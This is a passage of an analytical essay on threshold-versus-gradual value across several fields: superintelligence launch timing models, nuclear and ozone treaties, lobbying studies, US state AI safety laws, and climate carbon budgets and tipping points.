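Logarithmic returns make progress slower. Suppose nobody can tell whether the threshold in the running example has been crossed until AI is launched, and other dangers pose a 1% risk each year. Under the rule, AI should then be launched after 40 years, when the total reaches about 907 units, even though the chance of failure is still 52%. By then, another year of work would raise the chance of success by less than other dangers would lower it.

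### Counting only people now alive

Bostrom asks a different question, which is what launch date would be best for people who already exist. He begins with a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence ended ageing and kept everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 years. Launching therefore increases their life expectancy if

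(1 − risk of universal death) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

His next model allows for waiting. During the wait, safety research lowers the risk from AI, but people keep dying at a yearly rate m₀. After a successful launch the rate falls to m₁. Maximising expected years of life gives a close relative of Binder's rule:

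launch once P = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + k)

The table shows the best waiting times in Bostrom's model.

| Yearly fall in AI risk | Risk now 5% | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% | Risk now 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

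Long waits make sense only when the risk is high and falls at an intermediate or slow rate. If the risk falls quickly, the safety work is soon done, and if it barely falls, waiting achieves too little to justify the deaths that occur in the meantime. Discounting future life by 3% a year lengthens the 8-month wait in the second row to 2.6 years. If life after the launch is also twice as good, the wait drops to zero.

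Most of the gap between 8 months and the 29 years from Binder's rule comes from different assumptions about what is lost by waiting. The next table compares several of these assumptions for a risk that starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year.

| Cost of waiting | Yearly rate | Launch when AI risk reaches | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other threats to humanity, low estimate | 0.1% | 0.9% | 29 years |
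| Other threats to humanity, high estimate | 1% | 8.7% | 8 years |
| Deaths of existing people, Bostrom's rate | 2.5% | 18.6% | 8 months |
| Deaths of existing people, current rate | 0.75% | 6.0% | 11 years |

The last row shows a weakness in the model's short waiting times. Bostrom turns an average of 40 remaining years into a constant death rate of 1 in 40, or 2.5% a year. But the 170,000 daily deaths he cites come to only about 0.75% of the world's population a year, because most people now alive will die decades from now. With the current rate, the same formula gives a wait of 11 years. The true wait is shorter, since the death rate of today's population will rise as it ages, but it is still years rather than months.

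### A short pause, late

In the longer model with a safety windfall, AGI takes some years to arrive and planners choose how long to pause once it exists. In one of the eight scenarios in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, AGI is five years away, the risk falls by 5% a year until then, and the windfall follows the rates described earlier. The best pause is 9 months if today's risk is 20%, 16 months if 50%, and a little over two years if 80%.

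If planners could also choose how fast AGI arrives, a starting risk of 20% would justify skipping the five years and then pausing for 16 months, because a year of safety work reduces the risk much less before AGI than just afterwards. That recommendation depends heavily on the windfall, and if the windfall didn't appear, planners would have lost five years of safety work.

Several readers of the paper objected to counting only existing people. One argued that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled everything on a slim chance of immortality. Bostrom replied that he thought counting only existing people could be part of a more complicated view, but he wasn't defending it as the correct view overall. In 2003 he had argued that very long delays can be best if they lower existential risk and future generations count.

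The readers also disagreed about what people care about. One cited climate policy and nuclear waste, where governments plan decades or centuries ahead. Another cited falling birth rates and a survey in which participants did not find human extinction uniquely bad when asked directly. Bostrom thinks concern for current citizens describes government policy better than equal concern for everyone who might ever live. His critic agreed that governments don't weigh future people equally, but said this is very different from being indifferent to extinction.

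### The case for a long halt

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would almost certainly kill everyone. As Bostrom describes their proposal, nations would enforce a global treaty, with no end date, banning advanced AI, the computing infrastructure it requires and research into better algorithms. They still seem to want superintelligence eventually, and suggest that people genetically engineered for exceptional intelligence could help humanity make the transition safely.

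Nobody could get the same effect as a long halt by spending more. If the running example has three years left, a 30-year halt adds 600 units of work to the 160 that people would otherwise complete. That is 2.2 doublings, or 34 percentage points. Doing that much extra work without a halt would take eleven times the annual budget, even if research had no serial steps. A halt would also give people who haven't been born yet time to contribute, which no budget could do within three years.

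Very different moral views can each support a long halt if the risk is high enough. In Bostrom's model, which counts only people now alive, a 99% risk that falls by 1% a year justifies waiting 35 years. Under Binder's rule, the wait is about 240 years if other threats pose a 0.1% risk each year. Bostrom's disagreement with Yudkowsky and Soares could therefore come largely from how dangerous they think AI is and how quickly they think research can make it safer.

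Bostrom's main practical worry is that a tightly enforced global ban could become permanent. Development could not continue anywhere, and the people with influence might always be young and healthy enough to prefer another postponement. Enforcement might also require a powerful surveillance system that somebody could use for totalitarian ends. With weaker enforcement, development might continue in secret or in the least cooperative countries. But for someone who expects AI to kill everyone, even a permanent ban is better than launching it, and a weakly enforced ban may still delay it by some years.

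The same concern about other threats can also favour speed. Bostrom summarises a 2020 paper in which Aschenbrenner argues that faster economic growth could shorten the period when societies are advanced enough to destroy themselves but not yet rich enough to spend heavily on safety. This argument applies most clearly to slowing technology in general. Halting only advanced AI would still allow growth in other fields, but we would lose whatever AI could have added to defences against pandemics or war.

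Safety tests would make it less important to choose the right launch date in advance. Bostrom's last model assumes that people don't know how dangerous the first AGI is, and that each reduction in risk lets them run another imperfect test. The best plan is then to launch early if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing. In the scenario with AGI five years away, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 20.2% to 17.3%. In another scenario, testing shortens the average pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raises the average risk from 15.4% to 16.9%. The expected outcome still improves because people spend less time waiting when the system is safe. These gains exist only if whoever controls the launch will postpone it after a failed test.

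## Laws and treaties as discrete wins

A long halt in AI development would need a law or a treaty. Adopting either is all-or-nothing, since a bill that falls one vote short does not become law. People often treat the whole problem this way, but the value of a law or treaty varies by degrees, depending on how strong it is, how well it is enforced and how long it lasts.

### Votes and ratifications

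The threshold for passing a law or approving a treaty is usually public and exact, unlike the difficulty of a research problem. The US Senate, for example, needs a two-thirds majority to approve a treaty. The uncertainty is about how people will vote.

A treaty's chance of entering into force can depend as much on its ratification rule as on its level of support. Suppose thirty countries are considering a treaty, each has an 80% chance of ratifying it, and their decisions are independent. The treaty has a 97% chance of entering into force if any twenty ratifications are enough, but only a 1.2% chance if twenty named countries must all ratify.

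The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has a rule of the second kind. It opened for signature in 1996 and bans all nuclear explosions, but it enters into force only 180 days after 44 named countries have ratified it, as Reaching Critical Will's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)* explains. Nine of the 44 have not done so. The United States, China, Iran, Egypt and Israel have signed without ratifying, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026), while India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. Russia, the ninth, ratified in 2000 but revoked its ratification in 2023, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, so progress towards a formal threshold can be reversed.

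Even if each of the nine had an 80% chance of ratifying, independently of the others, there would be only a 13% chance that all of them did. (Some may be waiting for others, in which case one ratification would make the next more likely.)

### A treaty that works without being in force

Nuclear testing has almost stopped, but someone who counted only the test ban treaty's entry into force would score thirty years of work on it at zero. Countries carried out more than 2,000 tests in the five decades before the treaty opened for signature and have tested on only ten occasions since, according to the CTBTO, the organisation that runs the treaty's monitoring network. Only North Korea has tested in this century.

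The treaty doesn't deserve credit for the whole decline, because three of the countries stopped testing years before they could sign it. According to the United Nations' *Ending Nuclear Testing*, the Soviet Union last tested in 1990, the United Kingdom in 1991 and the United States in 1992. But France and China kept testing until 1996, and the treaty may have helped to keep all five countries from starting again.

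Entry into force would still allow short-notice inspections on the ground. The monitoring network already operates, and works better than the negotiators expected, according to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026). But the available seismic data can't settle whether China conducted a very small test in June 2020, as the United States claims. President Trump has threatened to resume American testing in response to the alleged test. The association expects that an American test would set off tests by other countries, so much of the value achieved so far could disappear quickly.

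### A treaty that began weak

The Montreal Protocol, by contrast, became stricter over time. Governments signed it in 1987, and it took effect in 1989. At first it required industrial countries only to halve their use of the main ozone-destroying chemicals. In London in 1990, governments agreed to phase these out by 2000, and in Copenhagen in 1992 they moved the deadline up to 1996. The consolidated text of the *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* lists five rounds of amendments, the latest in Kigali in 2016.

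The protocol's design made this easier. It required governments to review the controls at least every four years from 1990. By then scientists had better evidence of the damage and had identified two more chemicals that caused it. Amendments also had an easier threshold to meet than the test ban did. The Copenhagen Amendment needed any twenty ratifications, according to a United Nations handbook on the protocol.

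The US Environmental Protection Agency's web page *Amendments to the Montreal Protocol* describes the original agreement as a first step. Its chart shows each later amendment further reducing both ozone-depleting substances and yearly skin cancer cases. Someone who considered the problem solved in 1987 would have credited the first signing with all these reductions and given no value to the work that produced the amendments.

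### How often policy changes

Both treaties are famous, so they are weak evidence of how campaigns usually turn out. Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2009), in *Lobbying and Policy Change*, used something close to a random sample. They drew organisations from US lobbying disclosures, giving more weight to the more active ones, and asked a lobbyist at each which issue they had dealt with most recently. This gave them 98 issues between 1999 and 2002, some prominent and some as obscure as the payment rates for social workers in nursing homes. They interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials, and followed each issue for about four years.

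| Outcome | Issues after two years | Issues after four years |
|---|---|---|
| No change in policy | 68 | 58 |
| Modest change | 13 | 13 |
| Significant change | 17 | 27 |

Policy usually stayed the same, but when it did change, the change was significant in 27 cases out of 40. Baumgartner and his colleagues explain this by limited attention. Legislators can consider only a few problems at a time, and once they have made the effort to reopen a policy, they have little reason to make only a small adjustment. In one case, regulators cut the sulphur allowed in petrol by 90%.

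This is the lumpy pattern one would expect from all-or-nothing problems, except that 13 issues ended in partial wins. For example, campaigners who wanted health insurance to cover newborn hearing tests instead got 22 state grants of about $150,000 each.

The results also show that a failed attempt can be evidence that an issue is hard to change. Policy changed on 31% of the issues in the first two years, but on only 15% of the remaining 68 in the next two. Some of those 68 had probably been close to hopeless from the start. Policy still hadn't changed on 58 issues after four years, but that doesn't mean 58 campaigns failed, because on most issues somebody was lobbying to keep things as they were.

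Significant changes also don't always last. The researchers counted federal approval of a nuclear waste store at Yucca Mountain, Nevada, as a significant change. When they wrote, the Senate majority leader was promising that the store would never open, and its funding ended in 2011.

A side's overall resources correlated only weakly with its success (0.08), largely because well-funded campaigns tend to meet well-funded opponents. If one side doubles its effort, the other may therefore spend more too.

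### Small effects with high returns

Kang (2015), in *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector*, suggests that companies pay for lobbying even though it achieves so little because a tiny change in the odds can be worth a lot of money. Kang studied every US energy policy proposed outside the annual spending bills in 2007 and 2008, and grouped the main energy companies and trade associations into four coalitions: coal, oil and gas, nuclear, and renewables.

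Companies disclose their total lobbying spending but not how much goes to each policy. Kang estimated those amounts with a model in which each coalition spends on a policy until another dollar would bring less than a dollar of expected benefit. On average, all the lobbying on a policy changed its chance of becoming law by about 0.05 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.02 to 0.4. Yet the coalitions earned average returns of 137% to 152%.

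The coal coalition's figures show how both can be true. It spent an average of $292,000 lobbying on each policy, and a policy was worth about $802 million to it. Lobbying therefore pays for itself if it raises the chance of the coalition's preferred outcome by about 0.036 percentage points.

These are private returns, and lobbying that pays for a company may do the public no good at all. The curve Kang fitted to the data also flattens quickly. With no other lobbying, $66,000 in support of a policy raises its chance by at most 0.017 points, and $3 million raises it by at most 0.05. On the same curve, doubling the $3 million adds only another 0.011 points. For a law worth $1 billion to the public, the first $66,000 would do $170,000 of good, but the whole $3 million would do only $500,000. (The fitted curve is smooth, so the study can't show whether campaigns have a threshold of their own.)

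Opposition seems far more effective than support. Kang estimates that $3 million spent against a policy can lower its chance of passing by up to 1.2 percentage points. One explanation is that supporters have to win at every stage, from committee to the president's signature, whereas opponents need to win only once. But the 1.2-point estimate is imprecise, and the difference may disappear under another version of the model. A study of the 2009 US climate bill also found that companies that expected to lose from it lobbied more effectively than those that expected to gain, according to Big Think's *Study quantifies the effects of political lobbying on climate policy*.

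Kang warns against applying the results to other policies or periods. The results also exclude lobbying before a bill is introduced. A campaign that puts a neglected idea on the agenda could have a much larger effect than one that joins an existing debate.

### From 10% to 13%

Suppose a bill has to clear five stages and has a 63% chance at each, or about 10% overall. A campaign raises its chance at one stage to 82%, which brings the overall chance to about 13%. If the law would be worth $1 billion, the campaign does $30 million of expected good. If the campaign costs $10 million, that is three dollars of expected good per dollar spent.

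Nobody will be able to see this in the result. The bill will still probably fail, and there is a 97% chance that the campaign makes no difference. Even if the bill passes, the chance that the campaign was decisive is 3 in 13, or 23%.

Now suppose legislators may pass a weakened version that is worth $300 million. The table compares three campaigns.

| | Full law | Weak law | Any law | Expected value |
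|---|---|---|---|---|
| No campaign | 10% | 15% | 25% | $145 million |
| Builds support for both versions | 13% | 20% | 33% | $190 million |
| Defends the full version | 13% | 12% | 25% | $166 million |
| Pushes for a compromise | 8% | 25% | 33% | $155 million |

The second campaign does $21 million of good, about twice as much as the third. Someone who counted only passage would say that the second achieved nothing and rank the first and third as equals. Multiplying the chance of passage by the value of the full law would be even more misleading, because weaker bills usually pass more easily.

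A weak law can also affect what happens later. Let w be the share of the full value that it provides, q the chance that legislators later strengthen it, and p the chance that they would pass the full law later if they passed nothing now. Leaving aside the cost of delay, the weak law is the better choice if

w + (1 − w) × q > p

With w at 30%, supporters should accept the weak law whenever p is below 30%, even if the law will never improve. If p is 40%, they should accept it only if q is above 14%. For the Montreal Protocol, q turned out to be high. In other cases, a weak law may lead busy legislators to consider the matter closed.

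### When the session ends

Bills also have deadlines. In many legislatures, a bill that hasn't passed by the end of the session fails, and its supporters have to start again. By then, an election may have replaced the legislators who were willing to vote for it.

Suppose the full law would bring $50 million of benefits a year for the next twenty years, after which it would be obsolete. Passing it now would be worth $1 billion, and passing it in ten years would be worth half as much. The table leaves out the weakened version.

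| Situation | Value of the campaign |
|---|---|
| This session is the last chance | $30 million |
| A new 10% chance every two years, campaign affects this session only | $20 million |
| A new chance every two years, campaign raises all of them to 13% | $83 million |
| This session is the last chance, and the campaign starts after the final vote | Nothing |

If more sessions are coming, failure now matters less, because the later chances are worth about $349 million on average. Part of the campaign's value then comes from getting the law passed sooner. A closing window raises the value of extra effort from $20 million to $30 million, but only for money that arrives in time. The most valuable campaign is one whose effects last from session to session, perhaps because it has built an organisation or changed how legislators see the issue.

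Long campaigns are common. On 62 of Baumgartner's 98 issues, lobbying had begun before the two-year period in which the researchers first studied the issue, and it continued afterwards. But a change of president can turn a viable proposal into a hopeless one, because the president's administration took an active part in about a third of the issues and usually got its way.

### AI laws as a sequence

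A policy can become law even when a bill containing it fails, because legislators move provisions from one bill to another. Kang's 538 policies appeared in 445 bills. Congress enacted only five of those bills (1.1%), but 45 of the policies (8.4%) became law. For example, a tax credit for solar energy was part of an energy bill that failed, but it became law as part of the 2008 bailout of the financial industry.

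Something similar happened with AI laws in California, where the legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to write safety plans, be able to shut their models down and hire an outside auditor every year. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A year later he signed SB 53, a narrower law by the same state senator, Scott Wiener. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers, but it doesn't require outside audits.

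New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it after negotiating changes that cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. In July 2026, Illinois enacted SB 315, the first state law to require annual independent audits of large AI developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

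Counting only passage gives one defeat followed by three equal wins. This count leaves out the return of the audit requirement in another state two years after the veto. The work on SB 1047 probably contributed something to that return, though it is hard to say how much. The count also ignores how much the three laws differ in strength and how much they overlap. A company that has published a safety framework for California has already done much of what New York requires, so the second law adds less than it would have alone.

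The Illinois audits don't begin until 2028, which may be too late to affect how companies prepare for fully automated AI research. Greenblatt estimates about a one-in-four chance that AI research will be fully automated by September of that year. A federal law could also override all three state laws before then.

International rules on autonomous weapons have not got as far. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that countries meeting in Geneva in November 2026 agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. They did not commit to binding rules, and they missed UN Secretary-General António Guterres's 2026 deadline for starting negotiations. The UN's disarmament chief called the decision a "significant achievement", while campaigners called it a delay of two more years. Both could be right. The decision prevents no attacks by itself, so its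 value depends on how much it raises the chance of a useful agreement later.

The voting rule limits that chance. The talks take place under a convention that 128 countries have ratified, and proceed by consensus, so any one country can block a text. Even if each country independently had a 99% chance of accepting a text, the chance that none objected would be only 28%. Supporters could instead negotiate a treaty among willing countries, as governments did with the 1997 ban on landmines. This would remove the veto, but the largest military powers would probably stay out, as they did with landmines.

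### One bill or a hundred

A funder who supports a single bill with a 10% chance of passing will most likely get no law. With a hundred such bills, the funder can expect about ten laws, and usually between seven and thirteen if the bills are independent. Each bill is still all-or-nothing, but the successes and failures largely average out across the hundred.

A little more money rarely pushes a particular bill over its threshold, but among a hundred bills a few are likely to be close. Returns on spending across many bills can therefore be roughly logarithmic, as in a field with many research questions.

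Bills in the same legislature are not independent, though. The last column of the table assumes that two parties are equally likely to win a coming election, and that every bill has a 20% chance of passing if one party wins and no chance if the other does.

| Bills supported | Expected number of laws | Chance of no laws, independent bills | Chance of no laws, shared election |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 90% | 90% |
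| 10 | 1 | 35% | 55% |
| 100 | 10 | Under 0.01% | 50% |

If a hundred bills all depend on the same 50-50 election, there is still an even chance that none will pass. Working in several states or countries, or with both parties, spreads the risk better than adding more bills in one place.

Backing many small bills instead of a few large ones makes the total result less variable but doesn't by itself raise the average. A hundred bills worth $10 million each have the same expected value as ten worth $100 million, if every bill has the same chance of passing. Spreading money can raise the average when it goes where the first dollars have the most effect. On Kang's curve, $3 million spent in support of one policy raises its chance of becoming law by at most 0.05 percentage points. Divided among 45 policies, the same money raises each one's chance by at most 0.017 points, and the expected number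 of extra laws is about 15 times as high. That comparison leaves out the fixed cost of starting work on each policy, such as hiring people who understand it.

Even funders with large portfolios will find it hard to learn what works. To tell a 10% success rate reliably from a 13% one, an evaluator would need about 1,800 bills with a campaign and 1,800 comparable bills without. Few funders will support that many campaigns, so most have to rely on other evidence, such as whether legislators changed their positions after meeting the campaigners or copied the campaign's wording into a bill.

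## Carbon budgets, the 1.5°C target and tipping points

People often say climate change has a deadline, but they can be referring to a carbon budget, the 1.5°C target or a tipping point. A carbon budget is the amount of carbon dioxide (CO2) that people can still emit before warming reaches a chosen level. Dividing it by yearly emissions gives the number of years it would last. The 1.5°C target is a limit on warming that governments agreed to aim for. A tipping point is a level of warming beyond which some part of the climate system, such as an ice sheet, keeps changing by itself. Of the three, only tipping points are physical thresholds, and nobody knows exactly where they lie.

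### Computing a carbon budget

Long-term warming from CO2 is almost proportional to the total amount people have ever emitted. *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster, Walsh and colleagues, 2026) uses a median estimate of 0.45°C per 1,000 billion tonnes. At the 2025 rate of 42 billion tonnes a year, each year of emissions adds about 0.019°C.

They work backwards from a temperature to a budget:

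1. Human-induced warming averaged 1.24°C over 2016–2025, compared with 1850–1900. That leaves 0.26°C before 1.5°C.
2. Other greenhouse gases, and the loss of cooling as air pollution falls, will add about 0.10°C. That leaves 0.16°C for CO2.
3. At 0.45°C per 1,000 billion tonnes, 0.16°C allows about 360 billion tonnes, counted from the middle of the decade.
4. People had emitted 213 billion of those tonnes by the end of 2025, and feedbacks such as thawing permafrost use up about 7 billion more.

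For an even chance of staying below 1.5°C, these rounded figures leave about 140 billion tonnes, and the full calculation leaves 130 billion from the start of 2026. At 42 billion tonnes a year, the 130 billion would last 3.1 years, until early 2029. The Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) puts the remaining budget at 150 billion tonnes and this year's emissions at 43.3 billion, which gives about three and a half years.

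The date is much less precise than it looks. Forster and his colleagues say that the budget could be about 200 billion tonnes larger or smaller, depending on how far countries cut gases other than CO2. So at current emissions it could last almost eight years, or it could already be gone. The date also changes as scientists revise their estimates. The budget is now 370 billion tonnes smaller than the estimate for the start of 2020 by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research. Emissions account for about 250 billion of that. The other 120 billion, nearly three years of emissions at the current rate, came from revisions, mostly to estimates of how much air pollution has been cooling the planet.

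### What happens when the budget runs out

The first tonne emitted after the budget runs out adds as much warming as the last tonne within it. Suppose global emissions stay at 42 billion tonnes a year until some date, then fall in a straight line to zero over 25 years. The table applies the proportional rule to this scenario, with the same assumptions about other gases as in the budget.

| Emissions start to fall at the beginning of | Budget for 1.5°C runs out in | Peak warming |
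|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 2029 | 1.70°C |
| 2032 | 2029 | 1.79°C |
| 2037 | 2029 | 1.89°C |
| 2047 | 2029 | 2.07°C |

All four paths exceed the budget, so a pass/fail test would rate them equally, even though the last leads to more than twice as much further warming as the first, measured from today's level of about 1.37°C. Each year of delay adds 0.019°C to the peak, whether it falls before or after 2029. Cutting emissions sooner therefore has a steady speed-up value, and the end of the budget adds no deadline value.

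The date also depends on how emissions change in the meantime. If emissions fell steadily to zero instead of staying level, the same 130 billion tonnes would last twice as long, a little over six years. This agrees with a UN calculation, reported by Health Policy Watch, that staying within the budget would require emissions to fall steadily from 2025 and reach zero by 2031, which no government expects to happen.

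### Where 1.5°C came from

The 1992 UN climate convention committed countries to preventing "dangerous" interference with the climate, without giving a number. *Why setting a climate deadline is dangerous* (Asayama, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019) traces how a number was later chosen. Researchers and officials considered limits on greenhouse gas concentrations, ocean heat and sea level, but settled on temperature. From the mid-1990s, more and more of them adopted 2°C as the limit. The Paris Agreement of 2015 added 1.5°C, which seemed like a rhetorical aspiration at the time. After the IPCC published a special report on 1.5°C in 2018, campaigners began to treat 1.5°C as the safe limit instead of 2°C.

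So the 1.5°C target came from negotiation as well as science. Kopp, Gilmore and colleagues (2025), in *‘Tipping points’ confuse and can distract from urgent climate action*, say that governments based the Paris goals largely on evidence of economic harm and on concerns such as protecting vulnerable people. Fear of tipping points contributed, but no one had found a threshold at 1.5°C.

The agreement doesn't define how to tell when warming has reached 1.5°C, and different measures currently give different answers. Forster and his colleagues put human-induced warming at 1.37°C in 2025 and expect it to reach 1.5°C around 2030. The World Meteorological Organization's *State of the Climate Update for COP31* (2026) reports that warming averaged about 1.47°C from January to September 2026. October alone reached 1.75°C, as a strong El Niño (a natural warming of the Pacific) released heat from the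 ocean. Pan's *1.5摄氏度升温阈值99%被突破，厄尔尼诺还将推高全球气温* (2026) reports that the European Union's Copernicus climate service puts the chance that 2026 as a whole will exceed 1.5°C at more than 99%. It would be the second such year, after 2024. But a single year above 1.5°C doesn't mean that the long-term goal is out of reach, because El Niño raises temperatures only temporarily.

### Official statements in 2026

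UN Secretary-General António Guterres accepted in 2025 that the world would exceed 1.5°C. In September 2026 the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) became the first UN agency to say so unambiguously, according to Al-Monitor (2026). UNEP still treats 1.5°C as the goal, but its director, Inger Andersen, says it "must now be approached from above" (quoted in Eos). In this plan, called overshoot, warming passes 1.5°C, peaks, and falls back below it, ideally by 2100.

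UNEP's annual report on emissions followed in October, and Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) summarises its figures. Even with the lowest overshoot UNEP considers possible, warming peaks at about 1.7–1.8°C around the middle of the century. Keeping to that peak would require countries to cut greenhouse gas emissions by 18% by 2030 and 45% by 2035, compared with 2025. Their current pledges, if all kept, would cut emissions by 5–8% by 2030 and 11–15% by 2035.

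Lowering the temperature again would also be far harder than stopping its rise. Lowering it by 0.2–0.3°C through CO2 removal alone would mean taking roughly 440 to 670 billion tonnes out of the air. New removal methods, such as machines that filter CO2 from the air, currently remove about 2 million tonnes a year, which offsets less than 30 minutes of fossil emissions, according to the Global Carbon Project. Planting trees removes much more, but emissions from deforestation still outweigh it. Forster and his colleagues warn that when the amounts are large, removing a tonne may not cancel the effect of emitting one. A tonne emitted after 2029 does no more harm than one emitted before, but it would be unsafe to assume that either can be removed later.

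Governments tried to agree on wording about overshoot at the COP31 climate conference in Antalya, Turkey, in November 2026. The draft in the UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026) expressed "deep concern" that peak warming would exceed 1.5°C and recognised that "every increment of warming" would do more damage. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports that the conference never adopted it. Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, blame the European Union, which threatened to walk out unless the text mentioned a transition away from fossil fuels. They wrote for Third World Network, which usually sides with developing countries.

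The pact needed consensus, so it was an all-or-nothing decision, but its failure didn't waste all of the negotiators' work. They adopted separate decisions on finance and adaptation, and under the conference's draft rules, several unfinished items go automatically onto the next session's agenda.

### The argument over deadlines

The best-known climate deadline is the claim, from late 2018, that the world had 12 years left to avoid catastrophe. It came from the IPCC's special report, which said that warming would probably reach 1.5°C between 2030 and 2052 if it continued at the current rate. Headline writers took 2030, the earliest year when warming might reach that target, and presented it as the date of catastrophe.

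An earlier countdown began in August 2008, when campaigners at the New Economics Foundation gave the world 100 months to prevent a climate disaster. The deadline passed on 1 December 2016. In *Deadline-ism* (2016), the geographer Mike Hulme, a co-author of the paper by Asayama and colleagues, recalls the countdown and asks what it is now too late for. Anyone who had taken the deadline literally would have had to conclude that further work on climate change was worthless.

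A deadline for meeting a target can be accurate, though. In 2017 seven prominent figures wrote in *Nature* that the Paris temperature goals would become "almost unattainable" if emissions kept rising or even stayed level after 2020, as Legal Planet's *The Danger of Climate Change Deadlines* (2020) recounts. Emissions didn't fall, and UNEP has now reached that conclusion about 1.5°C without overshoot, though the 2°C goal is still within reach. The *Nature* essay was correct about the arithmetic of the 1.5°C goal, but it doesn't follow that 2021 was too late to do anything useful.

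Asayama and colleagues make several arguments against deadlines:

- Politicians who can't meet a deadline may extend it. They can do this by accepting a temporary overshoot, so that the date that counts becomes the one when temperatures come back down.
- They may also reach for solar geoengineering, which means reflecting sunlight to cool the planet. This would stop the warming quickly without reducing CO2, so somebody would have to keep it up until large-scale removal had caught up.
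- A deadline that passes without visible disaster makes climate scientists look as if they had cried wolf.
- Countdown clocks encourage policies that hit a number, at the expense of fairness and other goals.
- Talk of an emergency can help people who want more authoritarian government, and it alienates those who weren't already worried.

The prediction about overshoot has come true. Overshoot, which in 2019 was a way governments might avoid admitting failure, is UNEP's official plan in 2026. Every remaining path now involves overshoot, so the plan isn't necessarily evasion, but it does show that governments treat the deadline as movable.

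The main argument for targets is that they help people coordinate. Without an agreed limit, nobody could say that pledges for 2035 add up to about a third of what is needed. Asayama and colleagues accept that a date also makes an abstract problem easier to grasp. Wagner and Samaras, in *Do We Really Have Only 12 Years to Avoid Climate Disaster?*, call the 12-year deadline "both entirely wrong, and oh so right". The school strikes and several declarations of a climate emergency came in the months after the 2018 report.

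It is hard to tell how much the target has achieved. Greenhouse gas emissions grew by an average of 1.7% a year between 1990 and 2015, but have grown by only 0.8% a year since 2016, the year after the Paris Agreement. The agreement may have contributed to this slowdown, but so did cheap solar and wind power, which might have spread without it. The target may also bind governments only loosely. In laboratory games, players cooperated around a known threshold because they lost a great deal if they missed it, whereas a government that expects the world to miss 1.5°C by a tenth of a degree expects only the damage from that extra tenth.

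Dropping a missed deadline also has a downside. The research group Climate Analytics complained that UNEP's overshoot report said little about phasing out fossil fuels, in *UNEP climate overshoot report 'risks being call to apathy, not to arms'* (2026). The climate scientist Andrew Weaver told PBS that 1.5°C is not "some magical climate cliff" and that every tenth of a degree avoided means less damage. That is probably the most accurate message, but it is unclear whether it motivates people as much as a countdown does.

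### Thresholds in the climate itself

Tipping points are the best physical reason to think that damage could jump. Armstrong McKay, Staal and colleagues (2022), in *Exceeding 1.5°C global warming could trigger multiple climate tipping points*, count a change as tipping only if it sustains itself beyond some level of warming and has substantial effects over a large area. The change doesn't have to be fast or irreversible, though it is usually irreversible.

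As the Greenland ice sheet melts, for example, its surface sinks into warmer air, which melts it faster. Beyond some temperature, this feedback keeps the ice melting even if the warming stops. In West Antarctica, much of the ice rests on ground below sea level. If its edge retreats onto ground that slopes down inland, thicker ice is exposed to the sea and flows out faster, so the retreat can continue by itself. Parts of that ice sheet may already have passed this point.

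The estimates for where these thresholds lie vary enormously in precision.

| Part of the climate system | Best estimate | Range | Time for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenland ice sheet | 1.5°C | 0.8–3.0°C | 10,000 years (1,000 to 15,000) |
| Barents Sea winter ice | 1.6°C | 1.5–1.7°C | About 25 years |
| Arctic winter sea ice | 6.3°C | 4.5–8.7°C | 20 years (10 to 100) |

Kopp and colleagues cite a range of 1.4°C to 8.0°C for the Atlantic overturning circulation, the system of currents that carries warm water north. The narrow range for the Barents Sea is somewhat suspect because it comes from only two climate models. For Greenland, three estimates put the threshold at 1.5°C, 1.6°C and 2.7°C, and another model showed no threshold for collapse.

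Armstrong McKay and colleagues list nine tipping elements that affect the whole planet and seven with mainly regional effects. Warming in 2022, about 1.1°C, was already within the lower end of the estimated threshold ranges for five of them. Six tipping points become likely between 1.5°C and 2°C, including the collapse of the Greenland and West Antarctic ice sheets and the death of tropical coral reefs, and another four become possible. One more becomes likely at about 2.6°C, roughly the warming expected under current policies.

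### From many thresholds to a smooth curve

If scientists don't know where a threshold is, the expected damage rises gradually, just as the expected payoff from research does. Suppose someone's belief about the Greenland threshold is a triangular probability distribution that starts at 0.8°C, peaks at 1.5°C and ends at 3.0°C. This is only a rough approximation, because the real range has no such sharp ends. The chance that warming has crossed the threshold is then 32% at 1.5°C, 41% at 1.6°C and 70% at 2.0°C.

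Going from 1.4°C to 1.5°C adds 8.4 percentage points to that chance, and going from 1.5°C to 1.6°C adds 8.8. So the tenth of a degree just after the target matters about as much as the one just before it, even though the best estimate of the threshold equals the target in this case.

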